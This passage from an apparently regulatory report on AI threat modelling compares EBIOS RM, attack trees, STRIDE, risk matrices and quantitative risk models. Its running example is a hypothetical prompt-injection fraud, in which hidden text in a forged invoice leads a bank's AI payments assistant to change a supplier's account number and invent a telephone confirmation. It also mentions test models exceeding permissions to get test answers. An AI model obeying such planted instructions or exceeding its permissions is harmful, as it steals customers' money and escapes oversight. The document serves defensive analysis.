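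This split would also be useful to a regulator. Strategic scenarios stay valid longer than operational ones, since competitors will want research data for many years but the unprotected USB port may be gone by next month. For systems that need official security approval, ANSSI suggests revisiting the whole study every three years and the operational scenarios every year. A regulator could write the strategic scenarios for a sector and leave each firm to work out the operational ones, much as nuclear operators do under the IAEA's performance-based approach.

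The procedure's scenarios cover only intentional attacks, which is a serious limitation. ANSSI expects ordinary compliance with security rules to handle accidents, and its *Guide EBIOS RM* (2024), the newer French edition, keeps the restriction to intentional attacks. An AI agent that exceeds its permissions is neither a conventional attacker nor an ordinary accident, and standard security rules don't yet cover it in much detail. The format could probably cover such an agent, because ANSSI's definition of a risk origin (its term for the source of an attack) includes an "element" as well as a person or group. In the Hugging Face incident, the risk origin would be OpenAI's test models, and their objective would be the answers to their test.

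### Five general scenarios for AI

ANSSI has also worked on AI directly. ANSSI's *Building trust in AI through a cyber risk-based approach* (2025), which agencies from 18 other countries co-signed for the Paris AI summit that February, sorts the attacks specific to AI into three classes. Poisoning here covers changes to the model's parameters as well as to its training data. Extraction recovers confidential information, such as training data, from the finished model. Evasion alters the input so that the system behaves differently from what its owner expects. The agencies then describe five main scenarios:

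- Attackers break into the computers that host and manage the AI system.
- Attackers exploit a weakness at a supplier, for example in an open-source software library.
- Attackers use the AI system's connections to reach other systems, for example through indirect prompt injection.
- People rely too much on the AI system, fail to notice odd behaviour, or use AI tools that their employer hasn't approved.
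- Attackers corrupt the training data, and the model later gives wrong answers.

Alongside the scenarios, the agencies advise those who build and use AI to match a system's autonomy to the risk, with human approval where necessary, and to keep track of its suppliers. Developers and users should also check that the system needs each of its connections, monitor its behaviour, watch for new threats and train their staff. Policymakers should support research, build capacity to evaluate and certify AI systems, publish clear guidance, and get cybersecurity agencies and AI safety institutes to talk to each other.

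The agencies call their analysis an overview and don't rate how likely each scenario is. They note that poisoning takes considerable effort, but that isn't enough for a regulator to decide which of the five scenarios to deal with first. They also don't state which guideline addresses which scenario, although some matches are easy to guess. For example, cutting unnecessary connections leaves an attacker fewer ways to move from the AI system to others. The list is still a good place to start, because agencies from 19 countries agreed on it and it includes human failures, which EBIOS Risk Manager would leave to compliance. But as with a catalogue, the scenario-writer has to supply the victim and the steps.

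### The false invoice

A hypothetical bank offers its business customers an AI payments assistant. Suppliers email their invoices to a mailbox, and the assistant reads each one, looks up the supplier in the customer's records and prepares the payment. One of the customer's employees approves any payment above €10,000. Smaller payments to known suppliers go out automatically once software has checked them.

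The actor is a small criminal group with ordinary computer skills and nobody inside the bank. Its goal is to move a customer's money into an account it controls, and its entry point is the mailbox. The attack has six steps:

1. The group learns that a building firm uses the assistant, and finds out where the firm buys its timber.
2. It emails an invoice for €9,400 in the timber supplier's name. Hidden text on the page tells the reader to replace the supplier's account number with a new one and to record that the supplier has confirmed the change by telephone.
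3. The assistant reads the hidden text with the rest of the invoice and follows it.
4. The assistant prepares a payment to the new account.
5. The checking software compares the account number with the supplier's record, which the assistant has just changed, and finds that they match. The amount is too small to need an employee's approval, so the bank sends the money.
6. The group empties the account before the building firm or the real supplier notices.

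The immediate harm is a loss of €9,400 to the building firm or the bank. But the group can send the same invoice, with the names changed, to other customers. If this worked on 300 of them before anyone noticed, the loss would be €2.82 million, and the bank would have to suspend the assistant and check every supplier record it had edited.

The scenario assumes that the assistant has permission to edit supplier records and sometimes follows instructions it finds in a document. It also assumes that the checking software relies on a record that the assistant can edit, and that the group has an account whose holder's name is close enough to the supplier's to pass the bank's name check. A bank whose assistant can only read the records could therefore show that the attack stops at the third step.

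Van Landuyt and Joosen (2021) note in *A descriptive study of assumptions in STRIDE security threat modeling* that analysts tend to leave such assumptions unstated. As a result, a regulator may require a control against something that cannot happen at a particular bank. And if a software update gives the assistant permission to edit records, nobody may realise that a scenario the bank had ruled out now applies.

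### Filling in the steps

In ANSSI's terms, the six steps are an operational scenario. The strategic scenario is that criminals pose as suppliers to steal customers' money, and that would remain a danger even if the bank replaced the assistant with clerks. An attack tree helps an analyst find other ways to carry out the strategic scenario. The attacker's goal goes at the top, and the branches below are ways of reaching it. For the invoice fraud, the branches might be to trick the assistant, bribe an employee, or steal an employee's password. Each branch divides into smaller tasks. To trick the assistant, the group must get an invoice into the mailbox, get the assistant to obey it, and get the payment past the checks.

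The group needs only one of the main branches, but it must complete every task in that branch. A control that blocks one task therefore blocks the whole branch but leaves the others open. If the regulator protects supplier records from the assistant but does nothing about passwords, the group may steal a password instead.

STRIDE, a technique from Microsoft, works in the other direction, from the system to its weak points. Its name is an acronym for six kinds of threat:

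- spoofing (pretending to be someone else)
- tampering (altering data)
- repudiation (being able to deny an action)
- information disclosure
- denial of service
- elevation of privilege (gaining powers one shouldn't have)

*A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, by Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, describes how analysts use the technique. The analysts draw a diagram of how data moves through the system and look up which of six kinds of threat apply to each part. They then go through a checklist of specific threats for each pairing of part and kind of threat, and write up the realistic ones.

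In the bank's case, pretending to be a supplier is spoofing, and changing the account number is tampering. The invented telephone call makes it hard to prove later who authorised the change, which is repudiation. The hidden text gives an outsider the assistant's power to edit records, which is elevation of privilege. Using STRIDE would identify four weaknesses in different places, but someone would still have to recognise that they are parts of a single fraud.

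### Choosing which scenarios to write

Six kinds of attacker, ten assets and five entry points make 300 combinations, before counting technical variants. ANSSI's limits of three to six pairs of attacker and goal, with one to three paths for each, reduce this to between three and 18 scenarios. ANSSI recommends picking pairs that differ from each other and affect different assets, and giving priority within each path to the methods that take the attacker least effort.

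The least-effort rule is reasonable, but AI can change which method is easiest. A fraud that once required a fluent writer and a week of research may now take an afternoon, so a team that relies on past attacks may pick the wrong method for its scenario.

Recent and vivid cases also distort the choice, because people tend to think an event is more likely when they can easily recall an example. After the Hugging Face incident, a bank's team might focus on AI agents that escape from tests and overlook stolen passwords. Scoring each attacker's motivation, resources and activity gives the team another basis for choosing, but the same news can also bias the scores. ANSSI's vaccine maker handles this fairly well. Its executives worry about bioterrorism even though the team gave it a low score, so the company monitors the threat without building a scenario around it.

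In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to base scenarios on records of misuse rather than intuition. They drew on more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, which Google's Threat Intelligence Group had collected, as well as on public incident databases and expert advice. From these they selected representative attack chains, which are the sequences of steps an attacker must complete to reach a goal. They chose them by how often the attack occurs in real incidents, how much damage it does, and how much AI is likely to help the attacker.

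Rodriguez and colleagues then looked for bottlenecks, the stages where attackers usually get stuck because the work takes too much time, labour or expertise, or is hard to repeat against many victims. If AI makes such a stage easier, the whole attack may become more common. The researchers compare their set of attack chains to the basket of goods that statisticians use to measure inflation. Evaluators can test each new model against the same set and see which stages have become easier, provided they update the set as attacks change.

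This method is better than brainstorming because an outsider can see the criteria and dispute them, but the results are less useful to a regulator. Rodriguez and colleagues mention seven types of attack chain but list six: phishing, malware, denial of service, interception of communications, SQL injection (slipping commands into a database through a website) and attacks on previously unknown software flaws. These types are broad and don't specify a victim. AI is the attacker's tool in all six, so the list would not include the false invoice, which targets an AI system.

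The measurements by Rodriguez and colleagues are also dated. They tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved 12 of their 50 challenges and none of the hard ones, well before newer models finished Zero Energy.

No method based on past attacks will find a threat that nobody has recorded. ANSSI's fifth workshop provides a partial remedy. The team reviews the harms it listed at the start and looks for serious ones that no scenario covers. If the bank had listed "the assistant stops working on payday" but written only fraud scenarios, this check would reveal the gap, but it wouldn't help if the bank had never thought of that harm.

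Published lists of attacks can also share a gap. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026) sorts the attacks on language models in 932 papers into 507 types and compares them with six public sets of test attacks. None of the six includes an attack that disrupts a service. A bank using these test sets as its checklist would miss the scenario in which an invoice sends the assistant into an endless loop and delays everyone's wages.

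### How much analysts miss

To measure how many threats analysts overlook, a researcher needs to know how many apply to the system. Scandariato and colleagues had 57 master's students in computer science, working in teams of three to five, apply STRIDE to an online newspaper publishing system over three successive years. Two experts then compared the teams' reports with the threats in the STRIDE catalogue that applied to the system.

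In the first two years, ten teams took part. The average team found 21 correct threats, reported five wrong ones and missed 39. Its precision, the share of reported threats that were correct, was 0.81. Its recall, the share of applicable threats that it found, was 0.36. One team missed 52 threats, while another missed two but reported 15 wrong ones, the most of any team. Teams that spent more time did not find more correct threats, and the students seemed unaware of how much they had missed. In the third year, four more teams analysed a version of the system with security controls, with a precision of 0.76 and a recall of 0.31.

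In *Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared*, Tuma and Scandariato had 110 master's students, in 27 teams, analyse a home monitoring system that the students had already worked with for a whole course. Teams that examined each component separately had a recall of 0.62, against 0.49 for teams that examined pairs of interacting components. Precision was 0.60 for both. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) repeated the comparison but didn't count missed threats, so it could not confirm the difference in recall.

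These figures don't transfer directly to regulators. The participants were students, although those in the first study had more training than most practitioners at Microsoft reportedly received. The experiments also counted every threat equally, so a team could miss 39 minor threats and still find the few that mattered. And both tested STRIDE on parts of a system, whereas EBIOS Risk Manager follows an attack from beginning to end. But the first study probably understates how many threats were missed, because the experts counted only missed threats that were in the catalogue.

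Group discussion and good catalogues do not always fill the gaps in threat modelling. The students worked in teams with a catalogue of threats organised as trees, yet those in the first study still missed about two-thirds of the entries that applied. Scandariato and colleagues thought that the number of threats had overwhelmed the students. A longer catalogue could make this worse, unless someone first cuts it down to the entries relevant to the system.

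Separate groups may help more than a larger group. Scandariato and colleagues looked closely at two kinds of threat, information disclosure and denial of service, and found no particular threat that the teams repeatedly forgot. Suppose each team finds 36% of the threats and misses the rest at random. The share that *n* separate teams find between them is then:

1 − (1 − 0.36)ⁿ

This comes to 59% for two teams, 74% for three and 89% for five. Real teams would do worse, because some threats are harder for every team to find, and their combined list would also include every team's mistakes. Still, a regulator is well placed to try this, because it can ask several banks to write scenarios for the same kind of assistant without consulting each other, and then merge the lists.

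AI tools could serve as additional teams. *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) compared 56 threat models from six AI tools with the work of human novices and experts on two biometric login systems. The tools did poorly, especially on the threats that experts had identified. *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security* (2025) tested five language models on sorting threats to 5G networks into the STRIDE categories, and the most accurate got 72% right. Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and current ones are far more capable, so these results are weak evidence about what a regulator could get from AI today.

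A newer test had more favourable results. *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (Adamov, Fucci and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI-assisted tool with Microsoft's conventional one on two applications with deliberately built-in flaws, one of them an imitation bank. The tools could therefore be checked against a list of known flaws, without relying on anyone's judgement. The AI-assisted tool covered more of the flaws in both applications. But the researchers were testing their own product, and the applications are public, so they may have been in the underlying model's training data.

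AI tools also produce a lot of text that someone has to check. Shostack + Friends' *Lessons from Threat Modeling Intensive With AI* describes a course participant who gave ChatGPT the same prompt three times and got 20 threats on one run and 44 on another. Some participants got 50 pages or more, which nobody wanted to review. Variation between runs could be useful in the same way as variation between separate teams, but only if the regulator has enough experts to reject the bad suggestions.

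An incomplete analysis can still lead to better rules. In the third year of their study, Scandariato and colleagues had the four teams write security requirements before and after the STRIDE analysis. Beforehand, all four teams assumed that the system could verify its users, although their instructions had asked them to address that question. Afterwards, they required hard-to-guess passwords, encrypted transmission of login details and sessions that expire. They also began to plan for controls that fail, for instance by requiring records of who had done what. Four teams are too few to prove much, and some of the new requirements were so detailed that they prescribed particular technical solutions.

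## Rating scenarios by likelihood and severity

A bank with a dozen scenarios can't act on all of them at once, so it has to rank them. Most organisations do this with a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one axis and severity on the other. The analyst puts each scenario in a band on each scale, and the colour of the cell where the two bands meet gives its priority, from green (low) through yellow to red (high). A group can fill in a matrix in an afternoon. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) notes that people praise matrices most when they have little or no data, which is the usual situation with AI.

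### How a matrix gets the order wrong

In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) used mathematical analysis to find that a typical matrix can correctly compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, sometimes under 10%. The matrix gives many pairs the same colour and ranks others in the wrong order.

A hypothetical bank divides the yearly likelihood of an event into thirds and losses of up to €3 million into three €1 million bands. In the resulting grid, it colours the bottom row (low likelihood) and left column (low severity) green, the top right cell red, and the rest yellow.

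| Scenario | Likelihood in a year | Loss | Cell | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cloned voice orders a transfer | 35% | €1.1 million | Medium likelihood, medium severity: yellow | €385,000 |
| A stolen password opens the payment system | 30% | €2.9 million | Low likelihood, high severity: green | €870,000 |

The bank would work on the cloned voice first, although the stolen password costs more than twice as much on average. Moving the boundary between the bands would rank this pair correctly but misrank another. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a post on a management blog, explains why. A 30% chance of losing €1 million, a 15% chance of losing €2 million and a 10% chance of losing €3 million all have the same expected loss, and on the grid such points form a downward-sloping curve. The edges of the cells are horizontal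 and vertical, so they cannot follow the curve.

Better colouring doesn't solve the problem. Cox proposed three modest conditions: every red risk should be larger than every green one, a gradual rise in likelihood and severity should pass through yellow before reaching red, and equal risks should get the same colour at the extremes. Only one pattern for a three-by-three grid with three colours meets all three conditions, and the invented bank already uses it. Its red scenarios each have an expected loss of at least €1.33 million and its green ones at most €1 million, but the conditions don't ensure that a yellow scenario has a larger expected loss than a green one or a smaller one than a red one.

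Even the first guarantee depends on the €3 million ceiling. If the top band were "over €2 million", a 30% chance of losing €30 million would be rated green despite an expected loss of €9 million. Losses in AI scenarios often have no obvious ceiling, because the attacker can repeat the attack on many customers, as with the false invoice.

Risk matrices perform worst when the frequent harms are small and the rare ones are large. Cox found that they can then be "worse than useless", because ranking the risks at random would lead to better decisions. A bank's list of scenarios probably fits this pattern, ranging from frequent petty fraud to the rare collapse of its payment system.

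Some organisations replace the colours with scores and multiply them. This looks more precise, but it also means the ranking can depend on which end of the scale is worst. According to a summary by SPE, the petroleum engineers' society, a review of 30 oil-industry papers that recommended matrices found no agreed standard for scoring. Some users give the worst risks high numbers, while others give them low ones. Suppose one risk is in the middle of both scales and another is extremely likely but trivial. On scales from 1 to 5 where 5 is worst, they score 3 × 3 = 9 and 5 × 1 = 5, so the first is more urgent. If 1 is worst, they score 3 × 3 = 9 and 1 × 5 = 5, but the second is more urgent because lower scores are now worse.

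One proposed fix, from *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025), is to fill the grid from probabilistic forecasts of how severe a hazard will be. That would make the colours more consistent, but a regulator who already had such forecasts could rank the scenarios directly and use the grid only to display them. A matrix is still a reasonable way to start a discussion and set aside plainly minor scenarios, but it is a poor basis for choosing between scenarios in neighbouring cells.

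### Putting numbers on the false invoice

A quantitative model replaces the bands with estimates. The analyst splits the scenario into steps, estimates the chance that the attacker completes each one, and multiplies:

expected yearly loss = attempts a year × chance of success × loss per success

The chance of success is itself a product. For three steps it is

P(success) = P(1) × P(2, given 1) × P(3, given 1 and 2)

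The word "given" means that the chance of a forged invoice passing the bank's checks has to be the chance for an invoice that the assistant has already obeyed. This may differ a lot from the chance for an ordinary forgery.

All the numbers that follow for the bank's payments assistant are invented. An attempt is a batch of forged invoices that the criminal group sends to the bank's customers, and the group makes 40 attempts a year. Half reach the assistant, and the mail filter stops the rest. The assistant obeys the hidden text in one batch out of ten. Only one batch in twenty then gets past the bank's checks, mostly because of the name check on the receiving account:

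40 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.1 successes a year

A successful attack costs the bank €200,000, or about 21 payments of €9,400 before someone notices. The bank loses that amount in about one year out of ten and nothing in the others. Its expected loss is therefore €20,000 a year, although it doesn't lose that amount in any actual year.

The rate at which the assistant follows the hidden instructions is the least certain of these numbers, since it depends on the model, the wording of the instructions and the latest update. The number of attempts could also rise quickly if AI made forged invoices cheaper to produce.

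| Assumption | Successes a year | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| Best guess | 0.1 | €20,000 |
| Assistant obeys 1% of the time | 0.01 | €2,000 |
| Assistant obeys 30% of the time | 0.3 | €60,000 |
| Ten times as many attempts | 1 | €200,000 |

Analysts use Monte Carlo simulation to see what happens when several numbers are wrong together, which changing one at a time doesn't show. They give each input a range of possible values, then have a computer draw one value for each, multiply them, and repeat this many thousands of times. The resulting distribution shows the average and the chance of losing more than a given amount.

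Suppose the number of attempts and each of the three probabilities is independently equally likely to be half or double the best guess. Of the 16 equally likely combinations, one gives an expected loss of €1,250, four give €5,000, six give €20,000, four give €80,000 and one gives €320,000. Multiplying the best guesses gives €20,000, which is the median of these results but less than half their average of about €48,800. The average is higher because doubling a number adds more than halving it takes away.

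### Where the numbers could come from

To make real estimates of likelihood and severity, analysts need a consistent list of threats. Huwyler (2025) built one for this purpose in *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance*. It groups 53 sub-threats into nine domains: misuse, poisoning, privacy, adversarial attacks, bias, unreliable outputs, drift, supply chain and theft of intellectual property. Drift means that a model becomes less accurate as the world changes. Huwyler links each domain to types of loss, such as fines or damaged reputation, so that an analyst can translate a technical event into a financial loss and then run a simulation.

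Huwyler tested the taxonomy on 133 incidents reported between May and November 2025, and every one fitted. Misuse accounted for 61% and unreliable outputs for 27%. Categories as broad as "misuse" can include almost anything, so the complete fit isn't very impressive. Misuse would cover the false invoice (as prompt injection), deepfakes and employees' unapproved use of AI, which need entirely different estimates. Some entries also overlap. A tampered open-source model could count as poisoning or as a supply-chain problem, and a bank that estimated both and added them up would count the same loss twice. The shares can't be used as likelihoods either, because they are based on public reports. Huwyler suggests that bias and drift look rare because firms don't disclose them.

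SaferAI, a research organisation, has gone further by combining scenario-writing with quantitative estimates. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) set out the method in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Barrett and colleagues (2025) then built nine models of attackers who use AI. The attackers range from an amateur who redirects invoice payments to a state that spies on defence firms, and the other scenarios include ransomware, data theft and sabotage of electricity networks.

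Barrett and colleagues first estimated each risk without AI. For ransomware attacks on small firms, they assumed ten criminal groups that each make 200 attempts a year. They divided the attack into steps from MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue and estimated the chance of completing each one, such as 65% for spreading through the network and 80% for the final encryption. The chance of completing every step was 6.4%. At about $0.8 million per successful attack, the loss came to $102 million a year. They then checked whether the criminals' implied income was believable. If all ransomware criminals earned as much per person as these groups, they would collect about $600 million a year, not far from an industry estimate of $813 million for 2024.

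To account for AI, they used two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws. They asked experts how likely an attacker would be to complete a given step with an AI system that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached agreed to take part. Each had to make 50 estimates for the one scenario, giving a best guess, a highest and a lowest plausible value, a level of confidence and a reason for each. The experts discussed their answers in a workshop led by people with strong forecasting records, and then estimated again.

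According to SaferAI's *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, this took eight weeks and cost $10,000, so the team did it only for ransomware attacks on small firms. For the other eight scenarios, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five different experts. One human expert then checked the results for implausible values.

With the AI of late 2025, expected losses rose in nearly all the models, with the largest rise in the model of an amateur who redirects invoices. The number of attempts per attacker was never the main reason. Expected losses fell in two models, espionage and ransomware against large firms. Barrett and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulated experts' view that AI tools would hinder a skilled attacker, and partly to a technical fault. The simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the original estimates, which cut off the high values and lowered the average.

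The human and simulated experts had only one scenario in common, and their estimates of its risk could differ widely. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. When the estimates were multiplied together, the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as large with the human estimates as with the simulated ones. Comparing the nine scenarios therefore mostly means comparing one language model's guesses, and a regulator shouldn't rank the scenarios that way.

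The benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, are another weakness. Neither tests whether an AI system can deceive a person, although the invoice scenario depends on deception. The team also had to use Cybench's puzzles as a guide to ransom size. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), which took a related approach, likewise concluded that nobody yet has a standard way to turn test results into probabilities. The inputs are also out of date. The best systems in the study had solved 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench, and newer models have since broken into hardened networks. Barrett and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against using them directly for decisions.

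SaferAI defends the attempt with the history of nuclear safety. When work began on the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, one adviser asked, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" The American regulator partly rejected the findings in 1979. But the study had also found that seemingly minor events contributed more to the risk than the huge failures regulators had worried about, and the Three Mile Island accident, also in 1979, began with minor events. This is a good argument for building a model to see which steps matter. It is a weaker argument for relying on the model's totals, since the totals were the part of the 1975 study that critics attacked.

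### Attackers change their plans

A criminal group looks for another way in when a defence is strengthened, whereas a reactor pump doesn't fail more often when the operator reinforces a valve. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, criticised a formula that American agencies used to set priorities for protecting infrastructure from terrorists. The formula treats the threat as a fixed frequency, although attackers choose their targets partly by looking at the defences.

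The false invoice example shows how large the error can be. With the invented values, an attempt is worth €500 on average to the group (€20,000 divided by 40). Suppose the group could instead steal employees' passwords, which would bring in €400 per attempt. The bank buys a control that cuts the value of an invoice attempt to €100. A model with fixed frequencies predicts that the yearly loss will drop from €20,000 to €4,000. But the group will switch to passwords, so the loss will drop only to €16,000, and the control will save a quarter of the predicted amount.

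Cox instead proposes that the defender predict the attacker's best response to each possible set of defences, then choose the set that leaves the attacker with the least attractive best option. In the example, the bank would look for a pair of controls that covers both routes. This requires some knowledge of what attackers want and how much money and effort each option would take, which is often as hard to get as the frequencies. A regulator can still use a simpler version by asking, for each proposed control, what the group would do next and adding that route to the model.

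Barrett and colleagues also kept defences constant, arguing that attackers tend to adopt AI faster. A critic commenting on SaferAI's post argued that such effects can matter more than anything in the model, since attacks multiply when they are profitable and victims who lose enough money improve their security. SaferAI agreed that this was probably the biggest drawback of its models.

### Steps that succeed or fail together

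In the coin example, the errors in the four inputs were independent. In practice, a better AI model might help the group write more invoices, get them past the filter, word the hidden text and choose a convincing account name. If one coin decided all four inputs, the result would be either €1,250 or €320,000, and the average would rise from about €48,800 to about €160,600, even though the best guesses stayed the same.

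*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, found that most current models assume their inputs are independent, seldom with any justification. Analysts can estimate how the inputs vary together, but the number of pairs grows quickly, from ten for five inputs to 45 for ten, and poor estimates of the links may add more error than they remove. Barrett and colleagues dealt with part of the problem by asking about each step on the assumption that an attacker using an AI system of a stated ability had completed the previous one. An analyst with less time can calculate the two extremes, as with the coins, and report both.

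### Why detailed scenarios are persuasive

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the conjunction fallacy in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). The probability that two things are both true can never be higher than the probability of either one alone, but people often judge that it is. In one experiment, Tversky and Kahneman asked a group of professional forecasters for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group for the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that it and the United States would then break off relations. The second group gave higher estimates, although its question required an extra event. The invasion gave a reason for the break, which made the story easier to believe.

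A threat scenario is a story of this kind. The hidden line about a telephone call makes the false invoice more convincing, but it makes the exact scenario less likely, because the group might have invented some other excuse. A committee that rates scenarios by reading them will tend to favour those with the most vivid detail. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps guards against this, since every extra step can only lower the product.

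Multiplying the probabilities of each step can also make the estimate too low. Ten steps with an 80% chance each have a combined chance of only 11%, so a firm that wanted a low rating could get one by splitting the attack into more steps and ignoring that each step's probability should assume the previous steps succeeded. The product also covers only one route, and criminals are more likely to steal money by posing as suppliers in any way than by using the false invoice alone. Jackson and colleagues note that many models may for this reason work as lower bounds. Regulators should probably estimate the broad strategic scenario as well, and be suspicious if its probability is lower than the sum of those for the separate routes.

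### Experts who disagree

The experts Barrett and colleagues consulted disagreed most about quantities, and their disagreement grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. One expert's figure for attacks with AI was only a third of the figure without it, apparently because the expert had overlooked the starting value. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. Averaging nine experts' estimates can hide errors unrelated to the threat.

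Structured elicitation is meant to address these problems. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) describes the best-known form, the Delphi method, in which experts answer in several rounds, see each other's answers without names, and interact only in controlled ways, so that a senior person can't simply talk the others into agreeing. Some later versions give more weight to the experts who perform best. To identify them, a bank could ask its experts questions it already knows the answers to, such as how many employees clicked on last year's test phishing emails. This rewards people who know the limits of their knowledge, but experts who are right about test emails may not be right about a kind of attack that nobody has seen.

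It is less clear what to ask the experts. The critic of SaferAI's post thought estimates would be more accurate if experts were given a description of the AI system and asked directly for the yearly damage, because they would then allow for how attackers and defenders react. The critic also argued that if experts agree on every narrow question but disagree on the total, the model doesn't show their disagreement. SaferAI answered that experts find narrow questions easier and that each may imagine a different scenario when asked for a total. It cited older studies in which narrow questions gave better estimates, but hasn't tested this for AI.

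*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, from the research organisation GovAI, asked experts for the overall chance of an attack by a worm, a program that spreads by itself from one computer to another. Their median estimate of the chance of a $10 billion attack in 2026 would roughly triple if AI that could run such attacks were widely available. The sample was small, and the experts disagreed about which policies would help. A regulator could use overall estimates to see how worried experts are, and estimates for each step of a scenario to see where a control might go. Asking for both would take little extra effort, and a large gap between the answers would be a sign that the scenario leaves something out.

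### Severe events with no record

Experts on cyberattacks can consult decades of incidents. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that experts on biological attacks have no such record and must reason about events that have never happened. The most serious AI scenarios in finance are closer to the biological case, since no AI assistant has yet emptied thousands of bank accounts in a weekend.

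A clean record is weak evidence that an event is rare. If successful attacks happened at random three times a year on average, there would be a 5% chance of a year without one. So a bank whose new assistant has gone one year without a successful attack can't exclude a rate of three a year, which is 30 times the invented estimate of 0.1. A supervisor could exclude lower rates by pooling the records of many banks. If 100 banks each had one clean year, the supervisor could use the same 5% standard to exclude rates above 0.03 successful attacks per bank a year, provided that the assistants were similar and the banks would have noticed an attack.

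Rare disasters can also dominate the average. Suppose that one success in 100 goes unnoticed for a weekend and costs €20 million, while the others cost €200,000. The average cost of a success nearly doubles, to €398,000, and so does the expected yearly loss. Half of that loss now comes from an event that happens once in a thousand years. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that their experts could not easily estimate such extremes by intuition, and suggest modelling them separately. They also think decision-makers may prefer to know the chance of losing more than a given amount, which Kaplan and Garrick's curve shows.

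Analysts can't check a model of such events against what happened, so they use sensitivity analysis, varying each input across its plausible range to see how much the result changes. In the bank's case, varying how often the assistant obeys changes the estimated loss by a factor of 30, more than any other input in the table. That rate is also one of the easiest inputs to measure, because the bank can send its own assistant a thousand doctored invoices and count how often it obeys. Jackson and colleagues recommend this kind of analysis, but warn that the conclusions of some models vary widely across plausible inputs. When that happens, analysts can give a regulator only a range, such as €2,000 to €200,000, even if the regulator needs a single figure.

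### Comparing controls

A model with unreliable totals can still help a regulator choose between controls. Suppose a better mail filter would reduce the share of invoices reaching the assistant from 0.5 to 0.4, and a second check on receiving accounts would reduce the share that pass from 0.05 to 0.01. The filter lowers the expected loss from €20,000 to €16,000, and the second check lowers it to €4,000. With ten times as many attempts, the figures are €160,000 and €40,000. The second check is still better by the same ratio, and would be if the assistant obeyed 1% or 30% of the time, because the number of attempts and the obedience rate scale both losses equally.

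Jackson and colleagues point out that two models can give very different totals and still rank the possible measures in the same order. They suggest building several models with different assumptions and treating agreement between them as a reason for confidence. Agreement counts for less if the models share a mistake, such as the assumption that criminals will not switch to stealing passwords.

The ranking of the controls doesn't show whether a regulator should require any of them. If the second check costs €30,000 a year, it saves €16,000 at 40 attempts and so loses money, but at 400 attempts it saves €160,000 and is well worth having. A regulator considering such a rule would need to know roughly how many attempts banks face, and would do better to estimate that number than to refine the other three.

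## Turning scenarios into security standards

To turn a scenario describing an attack into a standard that tells firms what to do, drafters must decide which step of the attack to block and whether software or a person should block it. If they don't record those decisions, nobody can check later whether a requirement still has a purpose, or which threat a firm would fail to block by ignoring it. Evaluators of computer products have had a formal method for recording such decisions since the 1990s.

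### The derivation in the Common Criteria

The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as operating systems, payment terminals and electronic passports. Their general model, set out in *CC:2022* (2022), starts by defining the security problem. The drafter lists the threats, each made up of an attacker (or an accident), an asset and a harmful action, and can also describe the attacker's expertise, resources, opportunity and motivation. The drafter then lists any security policies that the owner or the law imposes, and assumptions about the product's surroundings, for example that users will not write down their passwords.

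The drafter next writes the security objectives, which are short, plain-language statements of how to solve the problem, and divides them between the product and its environment. For instance, a payment terminal might have to encrypt card numbers, while the shop has to keep strangers from opening the terminal. The drafter then translates the product's objectives into requirements precise enough for an evaluator to test, mostly by choosing from a catalogue of standard wording.

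A written rationale has two parts. The tracing shows which objective addresses which threat, policy or assumption. Each of these must have at least one objective, and each objective must address at least one of them. The same rule applies between the product's objectives and its requirements, so every threat is addressed and every requirement serves an objective. The justification argues that achieving the objectives would counter the threat by removing it, making the attack less likely to succeed, or limiting the damage, for example with backups or insurance.

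The Common Criteria don't cover how the drafter arrives at the list of threats, so a rationale can be complete even if the list omits something as ordinary as a stolen password. Evaluators also accept the assumptions as true without testing them, so drafters may make assumptions only about the environment, never about the product. That rule is useful for AI because it stops a drafter from assuming that a model will ignore instructions hidden in a document.

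### Requirements for the payments assistant

In the false invoice scenario, the threat is a small criminal group that uses hidden instructions to steal customers' money. A regulator could derive three requirements from this scenario.

| Objective | Requirement | Effect on the attack |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant cannot redirect money on its own | The assistant may read supplier records and prepare payments, but it cannot edit the records, and separate software releases the money | The software compares the invoice with an unaltered record and finds the new account number |
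| Text in a document cannot direct the assistant | A component with no access to other systems reads the invoice and passes on only the supplier's name, the invoice number, the amount and the account number | The hidden text reaches nothing that could carry out its orders |
| A person decides whether a new account is genuine | Before the first payment to a new or changed account, whatever the amount, the customer's employee telephones the supplier on a number already on file | The group can no longer invent the supplier's confirmation |

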